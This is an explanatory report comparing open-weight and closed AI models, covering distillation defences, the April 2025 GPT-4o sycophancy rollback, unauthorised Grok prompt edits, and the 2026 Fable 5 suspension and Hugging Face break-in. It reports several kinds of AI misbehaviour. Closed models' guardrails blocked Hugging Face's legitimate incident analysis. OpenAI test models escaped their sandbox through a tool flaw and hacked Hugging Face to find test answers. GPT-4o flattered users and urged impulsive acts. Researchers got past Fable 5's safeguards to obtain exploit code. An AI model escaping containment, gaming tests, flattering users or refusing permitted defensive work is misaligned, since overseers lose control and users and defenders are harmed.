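False alarms are a problem because most accounts belong to honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers' accounts while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. It flags 4,500 accounts that belong to copiers and 4,975 that belong to honest customers. The provider can look for links between flagged accounts to reduce errors, but an honest customer who shares a network or reseller with a copier may then lose access.

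Anthropic lets some suspected users keep their accounts if they verify their identity. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) describes the general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Identity checks slow down start-ups and students as well as people copying the model. They also can't stop someone who passes the check, uses the model normally and sells the transcripts.

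### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Providers have put much of their recent effort into protecting the reasoning text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as cited by O'Shei, reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also checks for leaked reasoning in the data that a model sends to outside tools.

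Even when the average is 0.2%, one method can work reliably. Anthropic describes a company that tried over 12,000 variations on Claude. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The provider has to find and block such methods before a copier can use them at scale.

Defenses against copying also affect honest users. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. A summary may omit that sign. Developers also sometimes edit a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as correcting an instruction or removing text that is no longer relevant. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the protected reasoning that follows it. Anthropic stops new API accounts from changing the context before Claude's reasoning in long conversations.

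Some defences change the answers. Google says it can respond to a suspected copier in ways that make the student model worse, and the US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillation. This avoids alerting copiers, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get altered answers without warning. A researcher who compared models using such an account might publish wrong results.

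OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that technology could solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Technical defences can make copying slower and more expensive, but the provider still has to give customers useful answers, and a correct program or a clear explanation is also a good training example.

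## Who keeps control after release

The provider of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it for everyone at once, because every request runs on machines the provider controls. This lets the provider fix problems quickly, but its mistakes reach every user just as quickly. The developer of an open model can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and nobody can change a copy against its holder's wishes without access to the machine that stores it.

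### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, and users received both the faulty version and the fixes without doing anything.

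OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked like improvements. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

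A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can test a new version before switching and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Businesses that use a closed model through an API can often stay on a dated version until the provider retires it, but ChatGPT's users could not choose to do so.

Open-weight developers can also publish corrected versions, and most operators would probably install one that fixed a fault like GPT-4o's. They have much less reason to install one that refuses more. Suppose 1,000 companies and five attackers run the same model, and its developer publishes a version that is harder to misuse for hacking. If every company installs it, 99.5% of the copies are up to date, but the five attackers still have the old version. So being unable to recall weights matters much more for misuse than for faults that users want fixed.

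### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change affected Grok's replies across X within hours, without any retraining.

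xAI issued the statement a day later. The person who made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could comment on changes. It had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

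These measures did not prevent a worse episode in July. xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and on 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI then reversed the prompt changes, as The Decoder (2025) reports. In an apology on 12 July, the company mainly blamed a separate code update. It said the update had added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours, including one about not being afraid to offend people, and had led Grok to echo extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

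OpenAI used the system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight, and a change to Grok's system prompt altered its public behaviour just as quickly. A provider that can repair a model in hours needs strict rules about who may change it. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice political changes, but only if the published text includes every instruction the service adds.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and writes their own system prompt is safe from this kind of interference, but if they use the model through someone else's chatbot, whoever runs it can change the prompt, as xAI's staff could.

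### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Governments can also use a provider's control over its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

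The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration code.

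If those tests are right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same work. It also took a tool away from defenders, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, but researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

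Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reports.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the directive did not come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The suspension would have been easier to justify if researchers had found a way to unlock abilities that no other public model had.

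### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote that users of a closed model had launched the attack by accident. He wrote that guardrails had stopped other closed models from helping with the defence, and that an open-weight model had then helped. He described the incident as the opposite of what some closed developers warn about.

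The two companies' accounts support the basic story. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's team first sent records of the attack to leading models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

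The accounts give weaker support to Ng's contrast between closed and open models. The "users" were OpenAI's own researchers, who were testing how well the company's models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that protect its public service, so the attack is not evidence of how well those protections work. An open-weight model of equal ability, with its refusals removed, might have done the same.

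OpenAI's part in the incident weakens the idea that a developer controls a model as long as it keeps the weights. OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in one of its tools. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI could at least deactivate and encrypt the prototype, since nobody else had a copy.

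Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only with the forensic analysis, which showed what the intruder had touched and which passwords and keys it had taken. A separate monitoring system, which also used AI, had already detected the break-in. Hugging Face doesn't say which model that system used. Fortune (2026) suggests a broader role for GLM-5.2, reporting that Hugging Face used it "to carry out its defense".

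The disclosure doesn't name the closed models either. A news report in Ng's newsletter, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with its stricter filter less than two weeks before the break-in, but no evidence shows that the new filter caused the block.

Providers can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic already had a verification programme in April 2026, when *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) described Claude blocking a question about new settings in Git, a common programming tool. The error message included an invitation to apply for an adjustment. Anthropic says its current programme has a tier for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own trusted-access programme after the attack.

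Hugging Face could probably have used a closed model for the analysis if it had arranged verified access beforehand, but it would still have had to send the attacker's data and the stolen passwords and keys to another company. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines avoided that, and Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It adds that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

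Ng goes further and concludes that open models make cyber defence easier and therefore increase safety. The incident is good evidence that they make defence easier, but whether they increase safety also depends on what attackers gain. Three weeks before the disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. The model cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models.

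Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The hospital and the gang can download the same model, but the hospital has to repair its systems without interrupting patient care. Most targets also lack the engineers and hardware that allowed Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 within days.

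### Monitoring, repair and suspension

Anthropic makes the main case for closed release. It says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a provider has to make attacks difficult, watch for those that succeed and shut them down quickly. When someone finds a new attack, the provider can block it for all users, as Anthropic did with Amazon's method.

A provider can't watch what people do with another company's model or a downloaded one. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the Fable 5 suspension, which supports Ion Stoica's objection to restrictions in one country. Hall reports that Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

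Closed release protects best against misuse of abilities that downloadable models don't have yet. This protection is temporary. About five months after Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on one hacking test. Defenders with early access could use those months to find and fix flaws, so even a temporary restriction may prevent a lot of damage. The delay helps less with software that its owners rarely update.

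In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in as an example when they introduced the bill, though the bill's draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Under such an order, a developer of open-weight models could shut down its own service but not the copies held by others.

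### Independence and concentrated power

According to *Media Monitor*, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. One argument for Huang's position is that people who want downloadable models will otherwise rely on Chinese ones. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. On independence in trade, Ng quotes David Sacks's view that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models already handle only makes the American models less competitive.

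The best reply is that a new American release would add to the Chinese models in circulation without replacing them. A model no better at hacking than the best Chinese one would give attackers little they don't already have, but a much better one would give them new abilities months early, and nobody could recall it. So an American open model could compete on price, language or general usefulness without adding much risk, but the case for releasing one is weaker if it leads in dangerous skills. Huang also has a commercial interest, since companies that run their own models need chips.

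Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change gives a different reason, saying the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. The Grok and Fable 5 cases illustrate the concern about concentrated power. In the first, one person inside xAI changed what a widely used chatbot said about politics. In the second, a single government order took a model away from customers around the world.

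Open weights only partly spread this power. A business that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever Moonshot or a government decides, as long as it can keep the machines running. But Moonshot chose the training data and how the model behaves, and it can stop publishing weights at any time. Running the largest models also takes hardware that few people own, so most users still depend on a host.

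Competition among closed providers also offers some protection. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These alternatives help if one company fails or behaves badly, but they wouldn't help much if a government gave every provider the same order. Downloaded copies are most valuable in that situation, but that is also when they would most hinder a government with good reasons to stop a dangerous model.

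### Inspection by outsiders

Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, is one of the best-known advocates of openness for research. In 2023, she and her colleagues published Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 saved versions of each from different points in its training. The training data were also public, so other researchers could trace how a behaviour had developed, which they could not do through a provider's API that offers only the finished model.

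Some experts compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. A programmer can read Linux's code, correct a faulty line and explain the change, but nobody can read billions of weights this way. Most developers also keep their training data private, so the comparison fits Pythia, whose training data is public, better than most open-weight models. And finding a weakness in a published model doesn't repair the copies attackers hold.

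Outsiders can still learn a lot from weights alone, as the experiments on Llama's clarifying questions showed. They can also inspect closed models if the provider lets them. SecureBio's special access to GPT-6.2 Astra led to a repair before release, which an independent study of published weights could not have achieved, but OpenAI chose the testers and set the terms.

Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Published weights let these academics work without a provider's permission. A legal right of access could give qualified researchers some of the same independence without releasing the weights to everyone, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

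Biderman supports openness but also takes misuse seriously. She co-authored *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Developers can't recall an open model after release, so they have good reason to leave out knowledge they wouldn't want to publish.

### Opening a model in stages

According to *Media Monitor*, many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety grows. Z.ai did a short version of this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

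A closed period gives users a chance to find what the developer's tests missed, while the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days of starting the rollout, though its tests before release had looked good. Other problems take longer to appear. If testers and users have a 5% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they find it within T days is:

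1 − 0.95ᵀ

That is about 51% after two weeks and 95% after two months. The calculation assumes that people are looking for the flaw and could recognise it. It leaves out methods not yet invented, which an attacker could use on the same weights years later.

Staged release works best if the developer is prepared to keep the weights private when the tests go badly. That is hard for a company that has already announced a publication date, or whose rivals have just published their weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't cover open-source models, so the decision to release remains largely with the developer.
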